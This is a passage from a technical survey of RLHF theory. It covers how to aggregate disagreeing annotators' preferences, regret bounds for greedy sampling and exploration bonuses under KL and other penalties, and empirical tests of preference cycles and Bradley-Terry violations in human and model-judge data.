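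But their result doesn't settle whether one person's gap of 4 should count as much as four people's gaps of 1. Under Bradley-Terry, a larger gap means only that a person chooses more consistently, so a careful reader looks the same as someone who cares a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out information about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and would rather see something else. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

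A Nash equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time, always picks A in the example, with or without C. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, defend this target even for a developer who wants a high average reward. They assume that each user follows Bradley-Terry and that every reward lies between 0 and some limit G. For any two rewards u and v in that range,

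2σ(u − v) − 1 ≤ u/2 − v(2σ(G) − 1)/G.

Let u be the reward of the Nash policy's response and v that of the best policy's. Averaged over users, the left side is the Nash policy's win rate minus its loss rate, which cannot be negative. The best average reward is therefore at most

G / (2(2σ(G) − 1))

times what the Nash policy achieves. With only A and B available, G is 4 and the bound is 2.07. The actual ratio is 1.2/0.7 = 1.71. At G = 10 the bound is 5, so the Nash policy could lose 80% of the achievable reward.

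Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better ratio if each user gives one comparison. The ratio for a pooled Bradley-Terry fit can be at least about G. When the policy must also stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, the ratio can grow exponentially in G, and it has no bound if the data can come from any distribution over pairs. This last case matters for online learning, where algorithms often choose the two responses together.

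Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response to appear about as often as people rank it first. In the example, that means A 70% of the time and B 30%. They object that both a pooled fit (without a KL penalty) and a Nash policy put all the probability on one response even when opinion is almost evenly split, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the policy. They also show that a pooled fit rewards dishonesty. Suppose 30% of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Response 1 has the highest Borda count, but if the 45% pretend to like it least, their favorite, response 2, wins.

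Pairwise data can't identify this target either. Kim and colleagues give two populations with the same win rate for every pair. In one, each of three responses is the favourite of a third of people. In the other, response 1 is the favourite of two thirds and response 2 is nobody's favourite. Their algorithm therefore uses a response's lowest win rate as an upper bound on the share of people whose favourite it is, which holds if those people vote for it against every rival. The policy plays each response in proportion to its lowest win rate, which gives 50%, 25% and 25% in both populations.

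The bound holds only if annotators choose without noise. In the opening example, 70% of annotators prefer A to B, but because their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, A wins only 51.7% of comparisons, and the algorithm would play A 51.7% of the time. A proportional policy also wins less often. On rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues' policy beat a uniform policy in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for a pooled fit and 77% for a Nash policy.

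| Target | Policy when A, B and C are available, without a KL penalty | Can anonymous comparisons identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | always B | no |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry fit | B if C is common in the data, otherwise A | yes, for a given mix of pairs |
| Nash equilibrium | always A | yes |
| Proportional | A 70%, B 30% | no |

If everyone had the same rewards, all four targets would give the same best response, so a proof that assumes one shared reward doesn't need to specify a target. When annotators disagree, a regret bound applies only to the target in one row of the table. A learner that settles on A has no regret by the Nash measure but loses 0.5 of average reward in every round. If it settles on B, it loses no average reward, but A beats B 51.7% of the time. A learner's regret can therefore grow like √T for one target and in proportion to T for another. Shirali and colleagues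 call the choice of how to combine people's rewards "a social and policy question".

### Regret with several imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* avoids the dispute by assuming that one ideal labeller defines the right answer. In each of T episodes, M sources label the same pair, and one member of the pair comes from a fixed reference policy. Each source may deviate from the ideal choice probabilities, and the deviations may depend on what has happened so far. But for each source, the absolute deviations summed over all episodes can't exceed a budget Γ. For example, a source that is off by 0.1 in 100 episodes and otherwise perfect has a total deviation of 10.

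When the learner knows how its actions affect later steps, as it does when each response counts as a single action, the regret is of order

d√(T/M) + dΓ

for linear rewards with d features. More sources average out noise, which shrinks the first term, but they don't reduce the second. Apart from the factors of d and logarithms, no algorithm can do better. To see why Γ is unavoidable, suppose one of two responses is slightly better and every source answers by tossing a coin. If the better response's true advantage in win probability is Γ/T, the coin tosses stay within the budget, and nothing the learner observes can tell it which response to prefer.

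Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse, with regret of order Γ√T. Ignoring d and constants, that is 1,000 for 10,000 episodes, four sources and Γ = 10, compared with 60 for the better algorithm. Unweighted regression lets a few biased labels in a poorly explored direction distort the estimate, and the learner then keeps acting on it. The better algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was uncertain about when it made them, so no biased label can move the estimate far. It needs an upper bound on Γ in advance, and its guarantee can fail if that bound is too low.

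The budget suits occasional mistakes better than lasting disagreement. Suppose the ideal labeller has the average reward gap from the opening example, so it picks A over B 38% of the time. Majority annotators pick A 73% of the time, so each comparison of A with B that they label uses 0.35 of the budget. If such comparisons continue, Γ grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The paper leaves populations with several legitimate objectives to future work.

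### Guarantees with known groups

When the developer knows which group a user belongs to, different users can get different responses. In the opening example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority yields an average reward of 1.9, while the best single response yields 1.2. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a guarantee for groups that the developer lists in advance, which may overlap. Each new user judges one pair, consisting of a response from the current policy for that user's groups and another drawn at random from the rest. With K groups, m responses and a group that makes up a share p of users, no fixed policy has an average margin of wins over losses against the learner's policy, within that group, of more than about

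√(m log K / (Tp)).

This holds for all groups at once. If individuals make Bradley-Terry choices, the bound of Gölz and colleagues then applies to each group, relative to that group's own best fixed policy. The ratio approaches 1 if nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The ratio for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a Nash policy that ignores groups. However, the theorem covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. With 10 responses and two groups, the smaller of which has 30% of users, it requires about 1.9 million comparisons to guarantee a margin of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Without a feature map, labels on one prompt provide no information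 about another.

A learner that knows which annotator gave each label could also estimate a separate reward for each person. This would require too much data unless people's rewards share features, as the tasks of Yang and colleagues do. Each annotator would then be one task, and data from all of them would help the learner find the shared features. However, the proof covers numerical ratings, not comparisons.

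### Preferences that drift

Drifting preferences, like changing features, make a learner's uncertainty estimates too small, but re-encoding old responses doesn't help, because θ* itself moves and old labels record opinions that people no longer hold. The learner has to discard those labels or give them less weight. Suppose the reward gap between two similar responses moves by 0.001 with every comparison. An estimate from the last w labels has a noise error of about 2/√w and lags behind the truth by about 0.0005w. The total error is lowest, at 0.24, with a window of about 160 labels, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. This is why Liu and colleagues need a limit on the total change in rewards. Pooled preferences can also drift when no individual's do. If the minority in the opening example grows from 30% to 33% of annotators, the pooled choices switch from A to B.

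## Does the learner need to explore?

Most of the learners so far choose comparisons partly because they are uncertain about them. Measuring that uncertainty is the part of the theory most disrupted when features change. V goes out of date, and its replacement for a general class of reward functions takes two constrained training runs per pair of responses. Most practical systems skip the measurement. They fit a reward model, train the policy on it, and collect the next comparisons from that policy, a method theorists call greedy sampling. Its success is puzzling, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) tries to explain it.

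One explanation is that the KL penalty keeps the policy spread out, so it keeps trying alternatives without an exploration bonus. If that is enough, both questions that Li and colleagues left open become easier, because the learner needs only a model that fits the labels. That model can be a network whose features change or a preference function with no underlying reward. Other theorists reply that the penalties used in practice are too weak for this, and that a learner that doesn't choose its comparisons carefully can miss better responses for a very long time.

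### How greedy sampling can learn

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives the argument in its simplest form, for a learner that observes numerical rewards between 0 and 1. The true reward function r belongs to a class of N functions. In each round, the learner fits an estimate r̂ to all past observations by least squares, then draws a response from the optimal policy for r̂, which is proportional to π_ref exp(η r̂).

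The first step is to find out what an error in r̂ costs. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and η = 1. The optimal policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. A learner that underestimates the reward gap by 0.2 gives it 69.0% of the time and loses 0.0042 in the penalised objective. If it underestimates the gap by 0.1, it loses 0.0010. Halving the error divides the loss by four, because the objective is flat near its maximum. In general,

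gap in round t ≤ η × E[(r̂ − r)²],

where the average is over prompts and over responses from a policy π′ that is optimal for some mixture of r̂ and r.

The second step bounds the error of r̂ on past data. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

Σ E_i[(r̂ − r)²] ≤ 72 log(2NT³/δ),

where the sum runs over past rounds and E_i averages over the responses of the policy in round i. The right side does not grow with the number of past rounds, so after many rounds r̂ must be accurate for the average past policy. However, the first step needs r̂ to be accurate for π′, which the learner may never have used.

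The KL penalty closes this gap. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that a policy which is optimal for any reward between 0 and 1 gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. Any two such policies therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on any response. The error under π′ is at most e^(2η) times the error under each past policy, and so at most e^(2η) times the average:

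gap in round t ≤ η e^(2η) × 72 log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1).

Adding 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on over T rounds gives about log T, and the regret is of order

η e^(2η) log T log(NT/δ).

This proof uses no feature vectors, no V and no potential lemma, so the learner can retrain every layer after each label. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' analysis of general reward classes also allows this, but unlike this proof, it needs the eluder dimension.

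### The theorems for comparisons

With comparison feedback, Wu and colleagues draw the first response from the greedy policy and the second from the reference model. They fit a reward, or a general preference function, to all past labels by maximum likelihood. With general preferences, the greedy policy is the Nash equilibrium policy for the estimated preferences. They prove regret of order d log T in both cases, where d is the eluder dimension. An earlier result by Ye and colleagues implied only √T regret for general preferences.

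Wang and colleagues analyse the same algorithm and remove the eluder dimension. They also work out the full dependence on η in the earlier proofs. The table omits constants and a factor of log(NT/δ).

| Labels | Greedy, earlier proof | Greedy, new proof | With a bonus for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | η e^(2η) d | η e^(2η) log T | the smaller of ηd and √(dT) |
| General preferences | (η e^(3η) + η³ e^(9η)) d | η e^(3η) log T, or η e^η d | the smaller of ηd and √(dT) |

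General preferences are harder to handle because a policy's gap depends on its strongest opponent, which the learner doesn't know. Wang and colleagues use the curvature of the KL penalty to show that this opponent can't be far from the learner's own policy, much as Lee and colleagues do for bilinear preferences. They then bound the gap by 2η e^η times the squared prediction error on comparisons between the learner's policy and the reference model. Moving from the current policy to past ones multiplies the bound by another e^(2η). At η = 1, the exponential part is 20, or 2.7 in the version that keeps the eluder dimension, compared with about 8,100 in the earlier bound.

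### The price of relying on the penalty

The factors grow very quickly with η. The last column shows the number of rounds after which the numerical-reward bound, with all its constants, guarantees an average regret below 1 for 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 0.05.

| η | e^(2η) | e^(3η) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 20 | 360,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3.3 million | 16 billion |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

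The bonus-based bounds have no exponential factor, so they are smaller than the greedy bounds once the penalty is weak enough. With an eluder dimension of 4,096 and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the greedy bound for Bradley-Terry labels is smaller up to about η = 2.8. For a network with an extremely large eluder dimension, the greedy bound is smaller up to a much larger η, although both bounds may then be too large to be useful.

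The penalties used in practice seem to be weaker than this. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites a KL weight of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which corresponds to η between 50 and 100. With rewards in [0, 1], e^(2η) would be at least 2.7 × 10⁴³. A wider range of rewards makes this factor larger, because the exponent is 2η times the range.

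The exponential reflects a real danger, which is that the learner may rarely retry a good answer it has underrated. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time. That answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0.5, but an unlucky first label leads the learner to estimate its value as 0. If the learner draws responses only from its own policy, it will try the answer again about once in 160 rounds at η = 1, once in 1,200 at η = 5, and once in 14,700 at η = 10. The optimal policy at η = 10 would give it 60% of the time.

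Drawing the second response from the reference model removes much of this danger, since the answer then appears in at least one comparison in 100, whatever η is. A small change to the proof uses this. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the labels nor the policy, so the first step needs only the variance of the error across responses. When one response in each comparison comes from the reference model, the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference is at least the variance of the error among reference responses. The current policy's probabilities are within a factor of e^η of the reference model's. For Bradley-Terry labels, the change replaces e^(2η) with e^η, which reduces the factor from about 22,000 to 148 at η = 5.

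The same reasoning works if both responses come from the reference model, so the learner's own policy adds nothing to the guarantee. Wu and colleagues in fact prove a similar result for offline data. If both responses in every pair come from the reference model and the labels follow Bradley-Terry, the greedy policy has a gap of at most ε after

6η e^(2η+1) log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons. With 1,000 functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 12,000 at η = 1 and 180 million at η = 5. Online collection has the same 1/ε rate in their analysis. The theorems therefore show that greedy sampling is safe under a strong penalty, but they don't explain why online data helped so much in the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

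Small simulations suggest that the exponential is pessimistic. Wang and colleagues used three prompts, three responses and five candidate functions, and ran each learner for 5,000 rounds with values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than a bonus-based method at small and moderate η, but higher regret when η was large. With nine prompt-response pairs, the eluder dimension is at most about 70, so greedy sampling has the lower bound only up to about η = 1. Its advantage in the simulations seems to have extended to larger η. In a different test at η = 1, with comparisons, six responses and linear models, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the bonus-based methods.

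### What each side counts as regret

The two sides score learners differently, so they often disagree about whether a learner has succeeded. The greedy theorems use the penalised objective. In the first section's example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy at η = 1 raises the better response's share only from 10% to 23%. A learner that follows this policy for 10,000 rounds has zero penalised regret but earns about 7,700 less plain reward than one that always chooses the better response.

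A weaker penalty (a larger η) brings the two measures closer together. Giving the better response 99% of the time takes an η of about 6.8, which makes e^(2η) about 790,000. More generally, the penalised optimum can fall short of the best response by up to log(1/p)/η, where p is the best response's reference probability. Letting η grow with T shrinks this shortfall, but e^(2η) soon makes the greedy bound too loose to be useful unless η stays below about ½ log T. The greedy theorem can therefore guarantee only that average plain regret falls like 1/log T, while the bonus-based bound of √(dT) doesn't depend on η and holds even without a penalty.

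The regret in the greedy theorems includes only the first response, as in Lee and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling. In the same example at η = 5, the second response has a penalised gap of 0.45, so averaging over both responses would add about 2,300 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, even if the first response always came from the optimal policy. For Bradley-Terry labels, the learner can avoid this by drawing both responses from its current policy. The coverage argument still works, but with the full factor of e^(2η).

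### The case for choosing comparisons deliberately

Always comparing against the reference model also makes good responses hard to tell apart when rewards span a wide range. Suppose two good responses are worth 10 and 9, and the reference model usually gives one worth 0. The good responses win 99.995% and 99.988% of their comparisons with it. A learner would need about 28,000 comparisons of each before the difference in their win rates exceeded one standard error, whereas in a direct comparison the better one wins 73% of the time. This problem doesn't show up in the greedy theorems because they limit rewards to [0, 1], where no response wins more than 73% of the time.

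*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed policy, the sampler, to generate the second response throughout each stage of training. The learner looks for a policy that beats the sampler nearly as often as the best policy would, adding a bonus for reward functions that predict a high win rate. Its final policy becomes the sampler for the next stage. If the sampler is much worse than the best response, each stage improves it by at least a constant amount, so it is close to the best after about R stages, where R is the range of the rewards. Win rates against it are then informative, and a policy's shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate.

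The number of comparisons is of order d R⁷ log N / ε². At R = 10, this replaces a factor of κ² = 4.9 × 10⁸ with 10⁷, but an analysis that scales with κ, as Li and colleagues' does, is better until R is about 22. The main theorem assumes that every win probability is linear in fixed features of the pair, though an appendix extends it to more general classes. It also needs the KL weight 1/η to shrink faster than 1/√T, so η has to be above 100 for 10,000 rounds. The greedy theorems are useful only when η is small.

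Bonuses of this kind take less computation than the uncertainty measures in earlier sections. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Since the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(ηr), log(π/π_ref)/η equals the reward up to a constant, and a learner can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds one term to the DPO loss. This term favours reward functions with a high penalised value relative to the reference model's average reward. If several functions fit the labels about equally well, the learner therefore chooses an optimistic one and then tests it. XPO needs no matrix or extra training runs, so it can still run when the features change. However, the bound in its guarantee still grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

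Chen and colleagues compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of data collection, using an existing reward model to label the data. The table shows the results after the third round.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
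| Chen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

Exploration adds less than one point on held-out prompts, which Chen and colleagues consider the more realistic test. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 is larger, but a different model judges those responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both bonuses push the policy towards longer responses. Their implementation drops part of their own bonus because sampling new responses during training was too slow, but they prove that this changes the guarantee only slightly when the KL weight is small.

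A separate experiment tested the pairing that the greedy theorems rely on, in which one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. With DPO and no bonus, the third-round win rate against the reference model was 89.4% with this pairing and 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy. With the reference pairing, the rewards of the model's responses barely improved between the second and third rounds. Greedy sampling thus worked better when both responses came from the current policy, as practitioners do it, than in the form that Wu and colleagues analyse.

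A badly designed exploration bonus can be worse than none. Li and Yan study value-incentivized preference optimization, a method by Cen and colleagues that measures optimism relative to a fixed baseline policy but draws both responses from the current policy. Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference model, and a baseline that mostly gives the best response. If the first comparison does not include the best response, the learner assumes that the other two are as far above the baseline as possible. It then keeps comparing those two, so it learns nothing about the best response. With probability at least 16%, the gap stays above ½ for up to e^(ηR)/2 rounds, where R is the largest allowed reward. For ηR = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Greedy sampling would not get stuck for long if its second responses came from the reference model, because a third of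 them would be the best one.

In the second example, the reference model almost always gives a worthless response, but it gives each of two good responses, worth R and R − 2, with probability 1/M. A learner that uses a bonus but always compares against the reference model observes both good responses winning and can't tell which is better. The lower bound is modest, a gap of 0.01 with probability 1/64 for the smaller of M and e^R/2 rounds. Greedy sampling does worse here. It starts at the reference model, so it keeps comparing the worthless response with itself until it happens to sample a good one, which takes about 2,500 rounds on average if M is 10,000.

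Li and Yan propose using the learner's latest policy as the baseline and comparing responses from two consecutive policies. They prove a penalised regret bound of order T^((η+1)/(2η+1)) that depends only polynomially on the other parameters. The exponent is 0.67 at η = 1 and 0.505 at η = 50. They conjecture that any bound without exponential factors must grow faster than √T. But their proof covers a single prompt, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it has little bearing on language models, which can write an enormous number of them.

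### Penalties other than KL

The e^(2η) comes from the KL penalty, which lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to e^η. Other penalties have the form

(1/η) E_ref[f(π/π_ref)],

where f is a convex function and E_ref averages over the reference model's responses. These are called f-divergences, and KL is the case f(u) = u log u. Some developers use them to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. One is the chi-squared mixed KL, with f(u) = u log u + (u − 1)², which makes large departures much more expensive.

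*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves log T regret for a bonus-based algorithm under a broad family of such penalties and Bradley-Terry labels. The bound is of order ηCd log(NT/δ), where C is the maximum rate at which a response's log-probability changes with its reward, divided by η. C equals 1 for KL, is below 1 for the mixed penalty, and is at least 1 for forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence.

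They also propose a sampler without a bonus, which favours responses whose probabilities would change most if the reward estimate changed. For KL, these are the responses that the greedy policy gives, so the method is close to greedy sampling. But in at least half the rounds, it draws one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. The gap shrinks like 1/T, but this guarantee holds only in the limit of many comparisons. Plain greedy sampling was competitive with both methods in their simulations, but they prove no results about it.

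A short calculation suggests that greedy sampling might do much better under the mixed penalty than under KL. Let u be a response's probability divided by its reference probability. Under KL, u grows with the response's estimated reward at a rate of up to ηu, which can reach η e^η. Under the mixed penalty, the rate is at most ηu/(1 + 2u), which never exceeds η/2. Repeating the first step of the greedy proof then bounds the gap by η/4 times the variance of the error among reference responses. Past data measure this variance directly because the second response in each pair comes from the reference model. The regret for Bradley-Terry labels would be of order η log T log(NT/δ), with no exponential factor.

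The mixed penalty is also stricter than KL at the same η. In the 10% example at η = 5, the optimal policy gives the better response 27% of the time, compared with 94% under KL. Reaching 94% takes an η of about 24, but a factor of 24 is still far smaller than 5e⁵ ≈ 742. The stricter penalty also complicates the comparison in Wu and colleagues' simulations, where the mixed penalty had smaller gaps than KL at the same η. It reduces how much the learner can gain or lose, so the gaps measure shortfalls from different targets.

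### What the greedy theorems drop and what they keep

When the KL penalty is strong, the general-preference theorem of Wang and colleagues requires neither fixed features nor Bradley-Terry preferences. It also does not need the feature diversity that Lee and colleagues require, because the reference model gives every response some probability. The theorem allows annotators to disagree. If each label comes from a randomly chosen annotator, the pooled win probabilities are a fixed preference function, and the learner's target is the Nash equilibrium policy for the whole group.

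Removing the eluder dimension still leaves the realizability assumption and the dependence on log N. If log N is eight billion, a naive estimate for a network with 8 billion weights, the numerical-reward bound at η = 1 gives no useful guarantee until about 10¹⁴ rounds. If the closest function in the class has a root mean square error of ε on past data, the bound on the gap stops falling at about η e^(2η) ε². With ε = 0.1, that is about 0.07 at η = 1 and about 1,100 at η = 5.

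The learner also has to refit exactly to all past data after every label, so greedy sampling does not solve the problem of one-pass learning with changing features. It then has to sample exactly from the policy that is optimal for the new estimate. A policy trained by gradient steps may miss that optimum, and it is then not guaranteed to stay within a factor of e^η of the reference model. If rewards lie in [0, 1], log(π/π_ref) should be between −η and η for every response. Developers can check this for any response the policy writes, since both probabilities are available.

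Finally, the guarantee requires every prompt to come from the same distribution. The proof shows that the estimate is accurate on average over past prompts, so it applies to future prompts only if they are similar. If users start asking legal questions after 5,000 rounds of cooking questions, the past data provide no guarantee about the new answers, however strong the penalty is. A learner with a valid measure of uncertainty could at least detect that the legal questions are new, but the greedy learner has no such measure. Its guarantee, like Li and colleagues', covers only the average prompt.

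## Do real reward models and real preferences break the assumptions?

Relaxing either assumption requires more comparisons, as the bounds of Lee and colleagues for bilinear preferences and those for general reward classes show. Whether the extra comparisons are worthwhile depends on how far real preferences and reward models depart from the assumptions, and on which responses they do so. An error that is small on average can still ruin a policy if it falls on the responses that training favours.

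### How often people disagree with themselves

Some inconsistency in people's preferences is noise, which Bradley-Terry allows for. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, measured this inconsistency. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

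If every choice were an independent draw and people favoured the better response equally strongly in every pair, they would have to pick it 80% of the time to make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39. A reward model that knew these people's preferences perfectly would then match only about 80% of their labels. Noise could therefore explain much of why Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels, as Ye and colleagues noted. The estimate is rough because it rests on 75 comparisons. It also can't distinguish random variation in people's choices from real changes in their preferences, and the guarantees allow only for random variation.

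Noise also produces cycles. Suppose a person values three responses at 2.77, 1.39 and 0, and labels each of the three pairs once. The labels form a cycle 7.5% of the time, even though the preferences are ordered. If the three responses are equally good, the rate is 25%. A count of cycles is therefore evidence against a reward only if it exceeds what noise alone would produce.

### Cycles in model judges

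Many measured rates come from language models acting as judges. These rates matter because the online RLHF experiments in earlier sections mostly used models as labellers.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses from two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Near-ties and noise could account for all of it. Consistent with this, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements generally became less transitive as the models it compared got closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout, and the paper suggests that this model could not tell the outputs apart and relied on biases instead.

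More capable models seem to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of forming a cycle on a test built from Quora questions. Part of this reflects position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or second. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios and scored their choices on an index of transitivity. The lowest score was 0.957, for Qwen 3 (8B), while Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models scored a perfect 1.000.

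Cycles among near-equal responses do a learner little harm. In the earlier example where each response beat the next 55% of the time, a policy that always gave the same answer had a gap of only 0.05. Position bias isn't a preference, and a developer can largely cancel it by showing each pair in both orders.

Some of the experiments used labels that could not form a cycle. UltraFeedback's preference pairs come from scores that GPT-4 gave to individual responses, and ranking responses by a single score never produces a cycle. Good results on such data are therefore not evidence of how well an algorithm handles cycles.

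### Cycles in pooled votes

On the Chatbot Arena website, people write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at triples of models in which most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. A Bradley-Terry ranking kept the three in that order in 77.29% of triples. The test ignores votes between the first and third models, so the remaining 22.71% does not measure how often preferences form a cycle. A pair with few votes can also have the wrong majority by chance.

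A better test is whether a model that allows cycles predicts new votes more accurately. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 1.8 million Arena votes and a smaller release from 2025. Its general preference model has four parameters per AI model and resembles the bilinear model. Plain Bradley-Terry had an average log-loss of about 1.05 per vote, counting ties as a third outcome. The general preference model and the other flexible alternatives lowered it by at most 0.0002, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of models that were never compared in the training data. If the Arena contains cycles, they are too weak or too rare to help with prediction.

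This is reassuring about models but is weaker evidence about individual responses, because cycles between responses to one prompt could average out over thousands of prompts. Pooling votes across topics can also create a cycle, just as pooling them across people can. If everyone ranks the models A > B > C on code, B > C > A on cooking and C > A > B on travel, and the topics are equally common, the pooled votes form a cycle. A reward model can represent all of these preferences because it takes the prompt as input, and the ranking within each topic has no cycle.

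When the cycle comes from pooling people instead, seeing the prompt doesn't help. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, therefore propose replacing a single ranking of AI systems with a Nash equilibrium for each kind of prompt or user. They also prove that, under a strongly convex penalty, the equilibrium moves by at most a constant times the error in the win probabilities, and that the constant grows as the penalty weakens. So a learner that ignores a mild cycle ends up close to the right policy under a strong penalty, but may end up far from it under a weak one.

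*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single model's answers can come from several competing orderings, each consistent, so that a cycle appears only when the samples are pooled, as can happen with votes from a crowd. Arena votes can't show whether one person's preferences cycle, because each prompt is judged only once. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't either, because they cover the same pairs twice rather than all three pairs in a triple.

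### Near-copies change the odds but not the order

The Arena votes do show one clear departure from Bradley-Terry. Bakshi and colleagues gave each pair of AI models a multiplier k, so that

log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j).

Bradley-Terry sets k to 1 for every pair of models. One study fixed k at 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related pairs, which were labelled from public information before any votes were examined.

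| Relation | k, votes from April 2023 to August 2024 | k, votes from April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. Each 2025 estimate is uncertain on its own, but together they differ from 1. The effect remained after checks on topic, timing and the choice of prompts.

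One explanation, from Thurstone, is that a voter's reaction to a response includes a random part, and if two responses are alike, most of that part is shared and cancels. If reactions to unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between reactions to two versions of one model. The data fit this explanation because k rises with similarity. In the 2025 release, similar wording alone predicted the effect well enough that the family labels added almost nothing, but in the 2024 data the labels still improved the prediction.

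The size of the violation depends on how ties are handled, which the theory does not model. Voters called 44% of comparisons between versions a tie, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Dropping ties gives the 1.37 in the table, while counting each as half a win gives 1.19.

This violation is much milder for the theory than a cycle. Since k is always positive, the response with the higher score still wins more often, so a best response exists and can remain in Saha's promising set. But the first equation of the proof, which gives each label mean σ(z·θ*), no longer holds. The learner also estimates how A compares with B partly from comparisons of each with other responses. In simulations from their model fitted to human votes, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the win rate between two related models from 3,000 votes against unrelated opponents. The typical error was 2.7 percentage points,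 nearly all of it bias that more votes would not remove. With 3,000 direct votes, the error was 0.9 points. The bias from indirect comparisons corresponds to the misspecification floor in the fixed-feature analysis.

For the two Llama models, the direct and indirect log-odds are 0.61 and 0.42, a difference of 0.19. If every comparison had an error of that size, the error would start to outweigh noise after about 460,000 comparisons, by the earlier calculation for 4,096 features. With the KL penalty, it matters after fewer comparisons. If the reference model gives two responses equally often, then at η = 5 a reward gap of 0.42 makes the optimal policy favour the better one by 8 to 1, and a gap of 0.61 by 21 to 1. Both policies favour the better response, so the error does no harm when the goal is only to find the best response.

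It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to reward models, because an Arena score describes an AI model across all prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. The closest test used 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Pairs of summaries from the same policy, which are what online RLHF usually collects, had a k of 1.17, but the estimate was 1.02 on the training portion alone. Among pairs of model-written summaries, people judged the more similar ones less decisively, which is the opposite of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

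If k were 1.17 for every same-policy pair, a learner that collected only such pairs would overstate every reward gap by 17%. Its optimal policy would be the one for η = 5.85 instead of 5, which a developer could correct by tuning η. The greedy bounds are more sensitive because the overstatement enters the exponent. At η = 5, it increases e^(2η) by a factor of 5.5. Mixing same-policy pairs with pairs from different models would be worse than using either alone, since one reward scale can't fit both.

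### The other responses on the list

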